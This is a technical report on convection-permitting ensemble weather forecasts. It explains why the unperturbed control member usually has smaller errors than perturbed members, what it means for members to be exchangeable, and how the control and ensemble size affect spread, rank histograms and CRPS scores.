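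2 × arctan(2) / 2π = arctan(2) / π = 0.35

A perturbed member therefore has a 35% chance of forecasting the temperature at one town more accurately than the control does. In a perfect ensemble the size of MOGREPS-UK, about six of the 17 perturbed members would do so on an average day.

The chance falls quickly when the comparison covers many places. Palmer and colleagues calculate it for several independent quantities of equal variance, with the squared errors added together:

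| Independent quantities | Chance that a member beats the control |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.0001% |

We can see why by treating each forecast as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity. The member is closer to the truth than the control is only if the truth lies more than halfway from the control to the member, measured along the line between them. The truth's typical distance from the control along any one line is s, however many dimensions there are. But the member's total distance from the control grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, because the member departs from the control separately in each.

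With 100 quantities, a typical member is 10s from the control, so the truth is closer to that member than to the control only if it lies at least 5s from the control in the member's direction. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by 5s or more about once in 3.5 million draws. Some members lie closer than 10s to the control, which raises the overall chance to about one in a million.

The atmosphere over a hemisphere contains many nearly independent weather systems. A perturbed member may forecast a low near Scotland better than the control does and a low near Japan worse, but its total error over the hemisphere will almost certainly be larger than the control's. Palmer and colleagues checked this in ECMWF's ensemble over areas ranging from the northern hemisphere (3,625 grid points) to a small European country (21 grid points). Members beat the control more often over smaller areas. Palmer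 and colleagues note that a forecast made worse everywhere, by contrast, would never be better than the control for southern England.

### Why more accurate members can make a worse ensemble

A centre could bring its perturbed members closer to the control by shrinking the perturbations. Palmer and colleagues tried this with ECMWF's global ensemble in 29 forecasts from April and May 2005. They cut the perturbations designed to grow over the next two days by 30%, and those that had developed over the previous two days by 50%.

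The individual members became more accurate on average, but the ensemble's probabilities became worse at separating occasions with above-normal temperatures about 1.5 km above the ground from other occasions. According to the formula for the members' error, reducing the spread to 70% of its correct value lowers a member's typical error from 1.41s to 1.22s, but the truth then falls outside the range of the members more often. Palmer and colleagues describe such members as tied to the "apron strings" of the control. In unpredictable situations, the members stay too close to the control, so the probabilities are overconfident.

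This test covers one variable in one spring on a coarse global grid, but the same trade-off appears at finer scales. In American experiments described in *Representing forecast error in a convection-permitting ensemble system*, extra perturbations made individual members less accurate but rainfall probabilities more reliable.

Perturbations can also be too large. Over 17 days in spring 2016, Frogner and colleagues combined perturbations from the larger-scale model with separate data assimilations for each member. At the start of the forecasts, the spread was too large for surface pressure and for conditions higher in the atmosphere, and the error of the ensemble mean increased for pressure. When they halved the perturbations from the larger-scale model in a follow-up experiment, the increase in error disappeared. Making the members more accurate improved the ensemble here because their perturbations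 had exceeded the real uncertainty.

### How far ahead the control is in practice

ECMWF compared its control member with a single perturbed member between December 2016 and February 2017. Both used an 18 km grid, so resolution could not explain any difference. The comparison used the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface over the northern hemisphere. This surface lies about 5.5 km up, and its height shows the pattern of large weather systems.

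The two forecasts had similar errors for about two and a half days. After that the control had smaller errors, and by day 10 its error was about the same as the perturbed member's shortly after day 9, a lead of just under a day. An earlier ECMWF account of the same results gives a similar lead both for patterns wider than 2,500 km and for those 650 to 2,500 km wide.

The theory predicts the clearest gap while the control is still close to the mean, but the plot may have hidden an early gap and made the errors look tied. ECMWF plotted squared errors on a scale that also had to fit the much larger values of day 10, so even a twofold difference between two very small errors would be hard to see. The early perturbations may also have been smaller than the errors in the analysis.

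An error that doubles in a given time grows by a factor of 1.41 in half that time. In Hohenegger and Schär's global ensemble, small differences took 40 hours to double, so a factor of 1.41 would correspond to 20 hours of lead time. This is close to ECMWF's figure, but partly by luck, because errors grow more slowly by day 10 and the ratio may no longer be 1.41. In their 2.2 km model, small differences doubled in four hours, so the same advantage would correspond to only two hours of lead time.

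In MOGREPS-UK, the control can be five hours older than the newest perturbed members. If errors in the position of showers doubled every four hours, they would grow by a factor of 2.4 in that time, which would more than cancel the control's advantage. Real errors of this kind level off within hours, so 2.4 is an upper limit. Errors in the large-scale weather, doubling every 40 hours, would grow by only 9%. The control could therefore forecast a front better than a newer perturbed member does, but forecast the showers behind it less well.

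ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, a page of guidance for forecasters, describes the control as "an equally valid member among the other perturbed ensemble members". This seems to conflict with its statement that each perturbed member is less skilful than the control on average over many forecasts.

A perturbed member can be a valid forecast and still have less average skill than the control. It is valid if the weather could plausibly turn out that way, whereas its average skill depends on how far it usually is from what happens. In a perfect 18-member ensemble forecasting a single Gaussian quantity, with the control at the mean, the control is the closest member on about 5.6% of occasions, almost exactly an equal share (one in 18). When the truth is near the mean, many perturbed members are also close to it, and when the truth is far from the mean, some perturbed member is usually closer than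 the control. The control has a smaller average error because it avoids the very large errors that occur when a perturbed member and the truth lie on opposite sides of the mean.

The control still differs statistically from the perturbed members, in that it lies near the middle of the ensemble more often than they do. ECMWF also warns in its guidance against treating the control as a definitive forecast.

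### When the control stops following the mean

The factor of 1.41 depends on the control staying near the ensemble mean. The control stays near the mean while errors grow in proportion to the starting perturbations, because equal and opposite perturbations then have equal and opposite effects. Once the growth is no longer proportional, the ensemble mean can move away from the control even if the starting perturbations average zero.

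Showers provide a simple example. Suppose a shower will give a town 10 mm of rain if it hits and none if it misses, and that it has a 20% chance of hitting. The mean is 2 mm, an amount that cannot occur, and the variance is 16 mm². The control has to forecast either 0 or 10 mm:

| Forecast | Average squared error (mm²) |
|---|---|
| Ensemble mean, 2 mm | 16 |
| Control when its shower misses, 0 mm | 20 |
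| Control when its shower hits, 10 mm | 80 |
| Random perturbed member | 32 |

If the control's shower always missed the town, the control would have a smaller average error than a perturbed member but would never forecast rain there. If its shower hit the town as often as the other members' showers, the control would in effect be another random draw, and its average squared error would be 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 mm², the same as theirs.

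The 35% result doesn't apply to such a skewed distribution either. When the control forecasts no rain, a perturbed member beats it only if the member forecasts the shower and the shower occurs, which happens 4% of the time. The two forecasts are equally accurate 80% of the time. Gainford, Frame and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Value of Clustering Convection-Permitting Ensemble Forecasts*, expect an ensemble to be roughly Gaussian early in the forecast and to lose that shape more often in summer convection.

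Hollan and Ancell (2015), in *Ensemble mean storm-scale performance in the presence of nonlinearity*, measured how soon the control and the ensemble mean separate in forecasts of severe storms. They started the control from the average of the members' starting states, so any later gap had to come from how the forecasts developed. The gap was significant within six hours of the start of a convective event. For large weather systems, they put the time at 12 to 24 hours.

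The control was also more accurate than the ensemble mean in nearly all of their forecasts. In a perfect ensemble, the mean would have the smallest average squared error, so either the members were a biased sample of the possible weather or the comparison favored another quality, such as realistic storm intensity. The result does not show how the control compares with individual members. Where the mean did better, Hollan and Ancell suggest using the member closest to it, which would have similar errors but be a forecast the model actually produced.

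Frogner and colleagues show this separation in a three-hour humidity forecast from a 20-member ensemble. The ensemble mean was much smoother than the control, while the control and a randomly chosen member had similar detail in different places. This is only one forecast, but averaging smooths any field in which the members disagree about the position of small features.

The control's distance from the ensemble mean also depends on the weather and on the quantity being forecast. In *Convective-Scale Practical Predictability Within Different Convective Regimes*, Flack, Clark and colleagues examined MOGREPS-UK forecasts of two floods. On 16 June 2016, a day of scattered showers, the control's total rainfall over the domain was close to the ensemble mean. On 15 September, when rain came from a front and intense storms near London, the control's total often lay beyond the 95% limit that the team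 obtained by resampling the members.

This limit measures the uncertainty in the mean. The September control had therefore stopped following the mean, but it was not necessarily unusual, because many ordinary members would lie outside the limit too. In June, the total probably stayed close to the mean because it combined many showers, whose individual errors partly cancelled, though the control could still have placed each shower as badly as any other member.

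Fog also depends on thresholds, and a control just on the wrong side of one may miss it altogether. Slides from the Met Office (2023) compare 2.2 km forecasts for ten cases. With an older set of parametrizations, the control indicated fog in 50% of the cases, while at least one ensemble member did so in 80%. An ensemble has many chances to produce fog and the comparison ignores false alarms, so this does not show that a perturbed member is better than the control. Newer parametrizations raised the control's detection rate to 80%, the same as the full ensemble's.

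### When stochastic physics changes the average weather

The derivation also assumes that the perturbed members and the truth have the same mean as the control. Stochastic physics can break this assumption even if its random numbers average zero. In the common SPP formula, for example, random values of +0.3 and −0.3 multiply a parameter by 1.35 and 0.74. These factors average 1.045, so the parameter is on average 4.5% higher in the perturbed members than in the control, unless the developers shift the random values to compensate. Equal and opposite changes can also have unequal effects, for example if warming starts a shower but cooling leaves the sky clear.

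The consequences depend on whether the shift moves the members away from the real weather or towards it. Let b be the difference that stochastic physics makes to the average. If the control was already centred correctly, the perturbed members' average squared error rises from 2s² to 2s² + b². If the unperturbed model had a fault that the noise corrects, the perturbed members keep an error of 2s² and the control's rises to s² + b². With s = 1°C and b = 0.5°C, the typical errors are:

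| | Control | Perturbed member |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.00°C | 1.41°C |
| Noise adds a bias | 1.00°C | 1.50°C |
| Noise removes a bias | 1.12°C | 1.41°C |

When the noise removes a bias larger than s, the perturbed members become more accurate than the control.

The AROME experiments by Bouttier and colleagues provide evidence that perturbed members can shift away from the control in convection-permitting ensembles. *Physically based stochastic perturbations improve a high-resolution forecast* (2023) notes that fine-grid models start too little convection when the large-scale weather does little to trigger it. On such days, noise that sets off some of the missing showers could make the perturbed members wetter than the control and closer to reality.

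The size of the effect varies between schemes. Clark and colleagues' boundary-layer noise hardly changed the total rainfall in two storm cases. When Frogner and colleagues tested SPPT in HarmonEPS for three weeks in 2017, it had only a small overall effect on spread and error, but it could still have changed the average.

A regional ensemble can also pick up a bias from the ensemble that supplies its boundary data. Frogner and colleagues compared boundary data from ECMWF's ensemble with paired perturbations made from older forecasts. The paired perturbations cancelled, as they are designed to. The ECMWF members had a small positive bias in surface pressure only six hours into the forecast, which the team attributes to SPPT, the stochastic physics scheme ECMWF used at the time.

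In MOGREPS-UK, recentring would remove a shift of this kind from the starting states, because the Met Office subtracts the mean of the perturbed global members. Recentring would not remove the shift from the boundary data, which come directly from the global members. The average of the perturbed UK members could therefore start equal to the control and drift away from it as outside air crosses the domain. On a single day, this drift would look the same as the control's ordinary departure from the mean. Averaging the difference over a season would reveal the systematic shift, because chance departures would largely cancel.

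## What it means for members to be exchangeable

Forecasters who estimate a probability by counting ensemble members give every member the same weight and ignore which ones forecast the rain. This loses nothing if the members' labels carry no information, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. The control member's behaviour shows that some labels do carry information.

### The definition

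Let X₁, …, X_K be the values that K members forecast for one quantity, such as tomorrow's rain in one town. Their joint distribution function M(x₁, …, x_K) is the probability that member 1 is below x₁, member 2 is below x₂, and so on. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, define the members as exchangeable if

M(x₁, …, x_K) = M(x_π(1), …, x_π(K))

for every permutation π, meaning every way of reordering the K values. In words, 2 mm in member 1 with 11 mm in member 2 is exactly as likely as the reverse. The members may disagree strongly on any one day, but someone could swap two labels throughout an archive of forecasts and no statistical test would detect it.

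Members with the same number in successive forecasts should also have no special connection. *Calibration of medium-range metocean forecasts for the North Sea* (2025) applies this condition to a 50-member ensemble of wind and wave forecasts. Member 7 in today's forecast is no more closely related to member 7 in tomorrow's than to member 12.

Exchangeable members must all have the same distribution, but this alone does not make them exchangeable. Suppose that each of three members starts either 1°C too warm or 1°C too cool, with equal probability. Member 2 always has the opposite perturbation to member 1, while member 3 is independent of both. Members 1 and 2 are never both too warm, but members 1 and 3 are both too warm a quarter of the time. Swapping the labels of members 2 and 3 would change these probabilities, so the three members are not exchangeable.

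Independence is a stronger condition than exchangeability, as Bröcker and Kantz show with balls drawn from an urn. If an urn holds two red and two blue balls, and balls are drawn without replacement, the first and second each have a 1/2 chance of being red. Red followed by blue has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as blue followed by red, so the draws are exchangeable. But they are not independent, because a red first ball lowers the chance of a red second ball from 1/2 to 1/3.

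Members with a joint Gaussian distribution are exchangeable when they all have the same mean and variance and every pair has the same correlation (Courbariaux, Barbillon and colleagues, 2018, *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model*). That correlation can be high. *Increasing NWP Thunderstorm Predictability Using Ensemble Data and Machine Learning* (2025) used machine learning to calculate the chance of a thunderstorm from each member of DWD's ICON-D2 ensemble. The members were roughly exchangeable, and the correlation between any two was about 0.85 at the start of the forecast.

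### Why grouping forecasts removes independence

Much of this correlation arises because all the members forecast the same day's weather. Bröcker and Kantz start from the common view that members are independent draws from a forecast distribution F_θ, where θ is the full state of the forecasting system on one occasion. Given θ, the joint probability is a product:

P(X₁ < x₁, …, X_K < x_K | θ) = F_θ(x₁) × … × F_θ(x_K)

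Nobody can collect many forecasts with the same θ, because the atmosphere never repeats itself closely enough. To check an ensemble, forecasters have to use a broader group T, such as all winter days or all days with westerly winds. The joint probability for the group is then an average of products:

(1/c) ∫_T F_θ(x₁) × … × F_θ(x_K) dG(θ)

Here G is the distribution of θ and c is the probability that θ belongs to the group. Reordering the values leaves each product, and therefore the average, unchanged, so the members are still exchangeable. They are no longer independent, because an average of products is not generally a product.

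Suppose half the days in a group are showery, with an 80% chance of rain in each member, and half are settled, with a 20% chance. On either kind of day, the members are independent. Each member has rain on half of all days, so if the members were also independent over the whole group, two members would both have rain on 25% of days. They actually both have rain on 34% of days, the average of 64% and 4%. Rain in one member makes it more likely that the day is showery, which raises the chance of rain in the other from 50% to 68%. Only member 1 has rain on 16% of days, and only member 2 has rain on another 16%.

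Members that are exchangeable but dependent given θ also remain exchangeable after grouping. Bröcker and Kantz therefore suggest assuming only exchangeability. They find that this loses little, because the standard test of reliability does not require independence.

### De Finetti's theorem

A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti appears to restore independence. For any infinite exchangeable sequence, there is a random quantity θ such that the members are independent once θ is known. If a centre could keep adding members to an exchangeable ensemble forever, its members would therefore be independent draws from a distribution that itself varies from day to day.

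The theorem does not hold for every finite ensemble. With the four-ball urn, the draws are not independent even when the proportion of red balls is known, because the first three balls determine the colour of the fourth. Drawing 18 balls from an urn of a million would be almost the same as drawing with replacement. Bröcker and Kantz point out that this approximation depends on the draws being few compared with the balls left in the urn, so a large number of members does not help by itself.

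An ensemble resembles a small sample from a very large population if its design could supply many more members of the same kind. Random physics meets this condition, since a centre can always generate another random sequence. Recentring does not quite meet it. The 17 perturbations that the Met Office takes from one global run are the members' differences from their mean, so they add up to zero. If the global members are exchangeable, so are these perturbations, but any two have a correlation of −1/16. They therefore cannot be part of an infinite exchangeable sequence, where correlations are never negative.

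A correlation of −1/16 is close to independence, but the same rule would give −1 for two members. The ensemble size needed for the theorem to be a good approximation depends on how the centre generates the members, and Bröcker and Kantz do not determine it.

### Exchangeable with each other, or with the real weather

Members can be exchangeable with each other and all be wrong in the same way. If every member is 2°C too warm on average, swapping their labels changes nothing, but the observation does not behave like one of them. A forecasting centre can often judge from the ensemble's design whether the members are exchangeable with each other. Reliability concerns whether the observation is also exchangeable with the members, and only a comparison with real weather can test it.

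Siegert, Stephenson and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts*, separate these assumptions with a simple model of the observation y and of each member xᵣ:

y = μ_y + s + ε

xᵣ = μ_x + βs + ηᵣ

The signal s is the part of the weather that the forecasts can predict, and β is how strongly the members respond to it. The noise terms ε and ηᵣ are independent and unpredictable. The members are exchangeable with each other whatever the values of the constants, because the same equation applies to all of them. The observation is exchangeable with the members only if μ_x = μ_y, β = 1 and the two kinds of noise have the same variance.

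Members can match the long-term distribution of the weather and still not be exchangeable with the observation. Suppose the real weather has a signal variance of 3 and a noise variance of 1, while the members have a β of 0.5 and a noise variance of 3.25. Both total variances are 4, so a member and the observation have the same distribution if their means agree. But a member's correlation with the observation is 0.38, while its correlation with another member is only 0.19.

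Siegert and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in the Met Office's seasonal system, GloSea5. They examined 24-member forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a large-scale pressure pattern, for 20 winters. They estimated a probability of over 99% that the signal-to-noise ratio was lower in the members than in the observations, but 20 winters were too few to show how large the difference was. Convection-permitting ensembles more often have too little noise, which makes them underspread.

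### Why every rank is equally likely

If the observation is exchangeable with the K members, it is equally likely to occupy any position among them. Call the observation X₀ and sort all K + 1 values from lowest to highest, assuming for now that no two are equal. There are (K + 1)! possible orders. Relabelling the values turns any order into any other, and exchangeability means that relabelling does not change probabilities, so every order has a probability of 1/(K + 1)!. The observation is in a given position in K! of these orders, because the members can fill the remaining places in any sequence. Its probability of having that rank is therefore

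K! / (K + 1)! = 1 / (K + 1)

With two members A and B and an observation O, the six possible orders are OAB, OBA, AOB, BOA, ABO and BAO. The observation is lowest in two, in the middle in two and highest in two. With 18 members there are 19 possible ranks, each with a probability of about 5.3%. On dry days the observation and several members may all be zero, and forecasters can then pick the observation's rank at random from the tied positions.

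A rank histogram counts how often the observation has each rank, so it should be flat apart from chance variation. A flat histogram does not prove reliability, however, because opposite errors can cancel. In a two-member temperature ensemble, the ranks might have these frequencies:

| | Observation lowest | Observation in the middle | Observation highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members too warm, half of days | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
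| Members too cool, half of days | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| All days | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Separate histograms for frontal and showery days might expose such errors, but forecasters should not choose the days by the members' values. If they kept only days with a high ensemble mean, they would partly be choosing days when the members were too high by chance, and the observation would tend to rank low even in a perfect ensemble.

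An ordinary rank histogram also covers only one quantity at a time. An ensemble could have a flat histogram for each of ten towns and still get the pattern of rain across them wrong. Hansen and Smith proposed a test for whole patterns, in which each member and the observation is a point in a space with one dimension per town. The tester leaves out each point in turn and measures the shortest network of lines connecting the rest. The length found without the observation is then ranked among the other lengths, and the histogram uses this rank instead of the observation's own.

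These lengths are strongly dependent, because any two networks share all but one of their points. Bröcker and Kantz proved that the test is still sound. Relabelling the points only relabels the lengths, so if the points are exchangeable, the lengths are too, and the proof that all ranks are equally likely applies.

### How real ensembles depart from exchangeability

A histogram of the observation's rank cannot show whether particular members behave differently from the rest, because sorting the members discards their labels. Courbariaux and colleagues instead rank each member among the others. In an exchangeable ensemble, every member should occupy every rank about equally often. The control would fail this test. If 17 perturbed members were independent draws from a symmetric distribution centred on the control, the control would have one of the two middle ranks 37% of the time, compared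 with 11% in an exchangeable ensemble.

Passing the test does not prove that members are exchangeable either. Members with paired plus-and-minus perturbations can all have the same distribution of ranks even though each is related differently to its partner than to the other members. To detect this, researchers have to compare the differences between pairs of members.

| Design | What the label reveals | Members that may be exchangeable |
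|---|---|---|
| Control plus perturbed members | Which member has no perturbations | All the perturbed members |
| Time-lagging | Age and starting analysis | Perturbed members of the same age |
| Plus-and-minus pairs | Which two members are opposites | Whole pairs, swapped with each other |
| Fixed multi-physics | Which biases a member has | Members with the same physics |
| Several driving models | Source of the large-scale weather | Members with the same driving and regional models |

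ECMWF used plus-and-minus pairs because it ran 50 forecasts but had only 25 perturbations from its ensemble of data assimilations. It added the first perturbation to make member 1, subtracted it to make member 2, and so on. If a perturbation has a typical size of s, the starting states typically differ by 2s between the two members of a pair and by 1.41s between members with independent perturbations.

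Lang, Hólm and colleagues compared the average differences between pairs of members over 41 days in *A 50-member Ensemble of Data Assimilations*. For the height of the 500 hPa surface, pairs with opposite perturbations had a clearly different average from other pairs. This distinction disappeared when each forecast had its own perturbation from a 50-member ensemble of assimilations, which ECMWF adopted in 2019.

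The pairing mainly caused problems in research, where tests often use only a few members to save computing. In *Ensemble size*, Leutbecher (2017) compared two-member tests using members 1 and 2, which were opposites, with tests using members 1 and 3. He warned that ECMWF's design did not fully meet the exchangeability condition for such tests. The Nordic, Danish, Irish and Dutch ensembles used a similar pairing for their boundary data, so the problem is not limited to global models.

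In MOGREPS-UK, members differ in age by up to five hours. Two members of the same age start from the same UKV analysis, so they are likely to have more similar showers than two members of different ages. Averaging over the whole day could hide the effects of age, because the members that are newest at 11 UTC are the oldest by 16 UTC. A test of exchangeability would have to sort the members by age at a given hour.

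GloSea5, whose members started on three different dates, provides some evidence that lagged starts affect exchangeability. Siegert and colleagues replaced the observation with one of the members and repeated their analysis. If the members were exchangeable, the substitute should have responded to the signal about as strongly as the others. But the analysis gave a probability of about 95% that the others responded less strongly. The team suggested lagged starts as a possible cause but warned that their statistical model might be too simple.

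Members with fixed physics keep their own biases from one forecast to the next. In the Canadian global ensemble that Courbariaux and colleagues used, odd and even members came from different models, so the ensemble as a whole would not pass their test. An ensemble can also depart from exchangeability in several ways at once. In a 2019 trial over the United States, described in slides from the Met Office (2020), one 12-member ensemble combined two start times with two packages of parametrizations, so it contained four types of member even though it had no control.

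*Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) treats the members of the University of Washington's regional ensemble as non-exchangeable because their starting states and boundary data come from several different sources. *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods* (2013) also classes the members of DWD's older COSMO-DE ensemble as distinguishable. In the Spanish ensemble, each member is a different pairing of one of four regional models with one of five driving models. Each member shares its driving model with three others, its regional model with four, and neither with the remaining twelve.

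A regional ensemble can also inherit such differences from a single driving ensemble. *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (Brener, 2023) lists Météo-France's global ensemble among those whose members are not exchangeable. That ensemble supplies the boundary data for the AROME ensemble, so the weather entering through the boundaries may differ systematically between AROME members.

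### Exchangeability within groups

Many of these ensembles are still partially exchangeable, meaning that members can swap labels within a group but not between groups. At any hour, MOGREPS-UK could have seven groups: the control, the two perturbed members of the same age as the control, and five sets of three perturbed members. This grouping would allow 2! × (3!)⁵ = 15,552 rearrangements of the labels, compared with 18! (about 6.4 × 10¹⁵) if all 18 members were exchangeable.

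*Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles* (2019) gives two practical checks. A member's average absolute error should depend only on its group, and the average absolute difference between two members should depend only on their groups. In MOGREPS-UK, members of different ages can therefore differ more than members of the same age without failing the second check.

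Exchangeability within each group is not enough to make an ensemble partially exchangeable. The same article describes an ensemble that combines ECMWF forecasts on 18 km and 29 km grids. Each set was exchangeable on its own, but every fine-grid member had the same starting perturbation as one coarse-grid member, which made those two more alike than other pairs drawn from the two sets. Swapping the labels of two fine-grid members would break this matching, so the combined ensemble was not partially exchangeable.

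Groups can also be exchangeable with one another. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) describes a global ensemble of 7,424 members, 256 from each of 29 versions of a machine-learned model. The paper's statistical model treats the versions as a sample from a larger population of possible versions, and each version's members as a sample of what that version could produce. The paper takes a ratio σ/τ below 1 to imply exchangeability, where σ is the spread between the versions' means and τ is the spread within a version.

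That threshold is too loose for strict exchangeability. Under the article's model, the correlation between two members of the same version is σ²/(σ² + τ²), while members of different versions are uncorrelated. A ratio of 0.9 gives a correlation of 0.45 within a version, so the members are far from interchangeable. With a ratio of 0.1, the correlation is about 0.01, and ignoring the versions would do little harm.

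### What random relabelling does

Anyone can make an ensemble formally exchangeable by shuffling its labels at random before each forecast. If every permutation is equally likely and the shuffle does not depend on the forecasts, the new joint distribution is the average over all K! permutations:

M_shuffled(x₁, …, x_K) = (1/K!) × Σ_π M(x_π(1), …, x_π(K))

Reordering the values only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the result is symmetric for any M. After shuffling, "member 1" might be the control today and a five-hour-old perturbed member tomorrow. Shuffling does not change the forecasts or the number of members with more than 5 mm of rain. It also cannot make the observation exchangeable with the members, because a control near the middle of the ensemble stays there whatever its label.

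Shuffling the members removes the information about which are newer, which have the same physics and which one is the control. Suppose that the average squared error is 1 for a new member and 4 for an old one, and that their errors are independent and average zero. A forecaster who knows which is which can give the new member a weight of 0.8 and the old one 0.2, which reduces the average squared error to 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.80. Without the labels, the forecaster has no reason to prefer either member, and equal weights give 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the new member alone. Real members have many errors in common, so the gain from weighting would usually be smaller.

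Shuffling only within groups avoids this loss. If three perturbed members of the same age are exchangeable, their individual numbers contain no useful information, so a forecaster needs to keep only their age.

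## How the control and ensemble size change the scores

Most ensemble scores depend on how many members there are and how the forecasting centre made them, but not on how the members are labelled. A control near the middle of the ensemble can make a reliable forecast look slightly underspread.

An idealised case shows how large these effects are. Each day, the true temperature and 17 perturbed members are drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1°C, and the control lies at the distribution's mean. The results for this case and its variants were calculated for this report, not taken from published work. In the formulas, n is the number of members scored and m is the number of perturbed members.

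### Comparing spread with error

The usual estimate of an ensemble's variance is

S² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)

where x̄ is the ensemble mean. If the members are exchangeable with the truth y, then over many forecasts

average of (x̄ − y)² = (n + 1)/n × average of S²

To see why, let 2V be the average squared difference between two members. S² is half the average squared difference between pairs, so it averages V. Exchangeability with the truth means that a member and the truth also have an average squared difference of 2V. The squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus their variance about the mean, calculated with divisor n. These two terms average 2V and (n − 1)V/n, so the squared error of the mean averages 2V − (n − 1)V/n = (n + 1)V/n.

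Dirkson and Buehner (2025) write in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that an earlier version of this result assumed that the members were independent. Fortin and colleagues (2014) proved that the members only need to be exchangeable. When a gauge reading is used as the truth, the evaluator also has to allow for the gauge's error.

The 17 perturbed members satisfy the formula exactly, but adding the control upsets it:

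| | 17 perturbed members | 17 perturbed members and control |
|---|---|---|
| Average S² (°C²) | 1.000 | 0.944 |
| Average S² × (n + 1)/n | 1.059 | 0.997 |
| Squared error of the mean (°C²) | 1.059 | 1.052 |
| Spread divided by error | 1.000 | 0.973 |

The control adds nothing to the squared deviations from the centre but counts as an extra member, so it multiplies the average S² by m/(m + 1), a reduction of 5.6%. It also makes the ensemble mean slightly more accurate. After the adjustment for ensemble size, the spread looks 2.7% too small, even though the perturbed members are perfect. With only two perturbed members and a control, it would look 15% too small.

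*Sonny-ENS* (2026), which describes a machine-learned global ensemble, uses another form of the adjustment. It subtracts S²/n from the squared error and compares the result with S². In the idealised case, the corrected squared error is exactly 1 °C² with or without the control, but including the control lowers the ratio of spread to error to 0.972.

Even with exchangeable members, equal spread and error do not prove reliability. Dirkson and Buehner show that the two can be equal when members vary too much from day to day, if the covariance between members is too high by a matching amount. Suppose the real temperature has a variance of 4 over a season and each member has a variance of 5. If the covariance is 3.5 between two members and 3 between a member and the truth, the ensemble variance is 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. In a large ensemble, the squared error of the ensemble mean is 3.5 + 4 − 2 × 3 = 1.5,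 so spread and error match even though the members vary more than the real temperature.

Dirkson and Buehner warn that tuning the spread to pass such a test can make the forecasts worse. They propose instead comparing the long-term mean and variance of the members with those of the truth, and the correlation between members with the correlation between a member and the truth.

### The dip in the rank histogram

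If the control and the 17 perturbed members were all exchangeable with the truth, the truth would have a 5.26% probability of falling in each of the 19 ranks.

The truth is lowest when it is below both the control and every perturbed member. Among the truth and the m perturbed members, each value has a probability of 1/(m + 1) of being the lowest. The lowest value is below the control unless all m + 1 values are above it, which has a probability of 2^−(m+1). Each end rank therefore has a probability of

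(1 − 2^−(m+1)) / (m + 1)

For 17 perturbed members this is 5.56%, or 5.6% more than in a flat histogram. For two it is 29.2% instead of 25%, an excess of 17%. The same reasoning gives the probability that exactly j members lie below the truth:

[1 − B(j)] / (m + 1)

where B(j) is the probability of j heads in m + 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 17 perturbed members, the middle rank has a probability of 4.53%, which is 14% below the flat level. The histogram has a dip in the middle and slightly raised, nearly level sides, whereas an underspread ensemble typically has a U-shaped histogram. The result does not depend on the Gaussian shape, since it only requires the control to be at the median.

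An evaluator would need a lot of data to notice the dip. The chi-squared test, a standard test of flatness, adds up the squared departures from the expected counts. With about 1,300 independent forecasts, the dip would raise the result by one standard deviation of its chance variation. A forecasting centre can collect that many cases from a network of stations, although cases from nearby stations or successive hours are not independent.

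### The CRPS and its cost for small ensembles

The CRPS compares the whole forecast distribution with what happened:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x − y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the fraction of members at or below x, and H is 0 below the observed value and 1 from there upwards. An equivalent formula uses the distances between the values:

CRPS = (1/n) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/2n²) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xₖ|

The first term is the members' average absolute error. The second term gives credit for spread, so that members are not penalised for differing when the outcome is uncertain. The double sum counts every pair twice and includes each member's zero difference from itself. The fair CRPS leaves out those zeros when it takes the average:

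fair CRPS = (1/n) Σ|xᵢ − y| − [1/2n(n − 1)] ΣΣ|xᵢ − xₖ|

The six rainfall forecasts are 0, 1, 2, 5, 5 and 11 mm, and the gauge measured 9 mm. The absolute errors add up to 34 mm, an average of 5.67 mm. The double sum is 140 mm, so the spread term is 140/72 = 1.94 mm in the ordinary score and 140/60 = 2.33 mm in the fair one. The CRPS is therefore 3.72 mm and the fair CRPS 3.33 mm. The CRPS of a single forecast is its absolute error, so the control's forecast of 2 mm would score 7 mm.

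The Brier score, a simpler score, shows why the ordinary version favours overconfidence. It is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. In an example from Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, an event happens a quarter of the time and the ensemble has one member. If that member never forecasts the event, the average score is 0.25. If it forecasts the event at random a quarter of the time, as a reliable ensemble's members would, the average score is worse, at 0.375.

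Ferro calls a score fair if an ensemble of independently drawn members scores best on average when the members come from the same distribution as the truth. The ordinary CRPS is not fair. When the truth has a standard deviation of 1, Ferro finds that the ordinary CRPS is best for members with a spread of 0.38 in a two-member ensemble, 0.63 with four members and 0.79 with eight. The same calculation for 17 members gives 0.89, so a centre that tuned an ensemble of this size to the ordinary CRPS would make its spread 11% too small.

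Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, derived the cost of having only n members:

average CRPS for n members = average CRPS for infinitely many + D/2n

where D is the average absolute difference between two members. This requires the members to be exchangeable with each other, but not with the truth. Without exchangeability, nobody could say how far a new member would typically lie from the existing ones, or how accurate it would be. An evaluator can use the formula to estimate the score of a larger or smaller ensemble. To go from n to N members, the evaluator subtracts (N − n)D/2Nn, and the fair CRPS is the result when N is infinite. The correction depends only on the members' spread, not on the observations.

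If the ensemble is reliable, so that the truth is also exchangeable with the members, the average score for n members is (1 + 1/n) times the score for infinitely many. This shortcut works even for a single member, for which D cannot be estimated.

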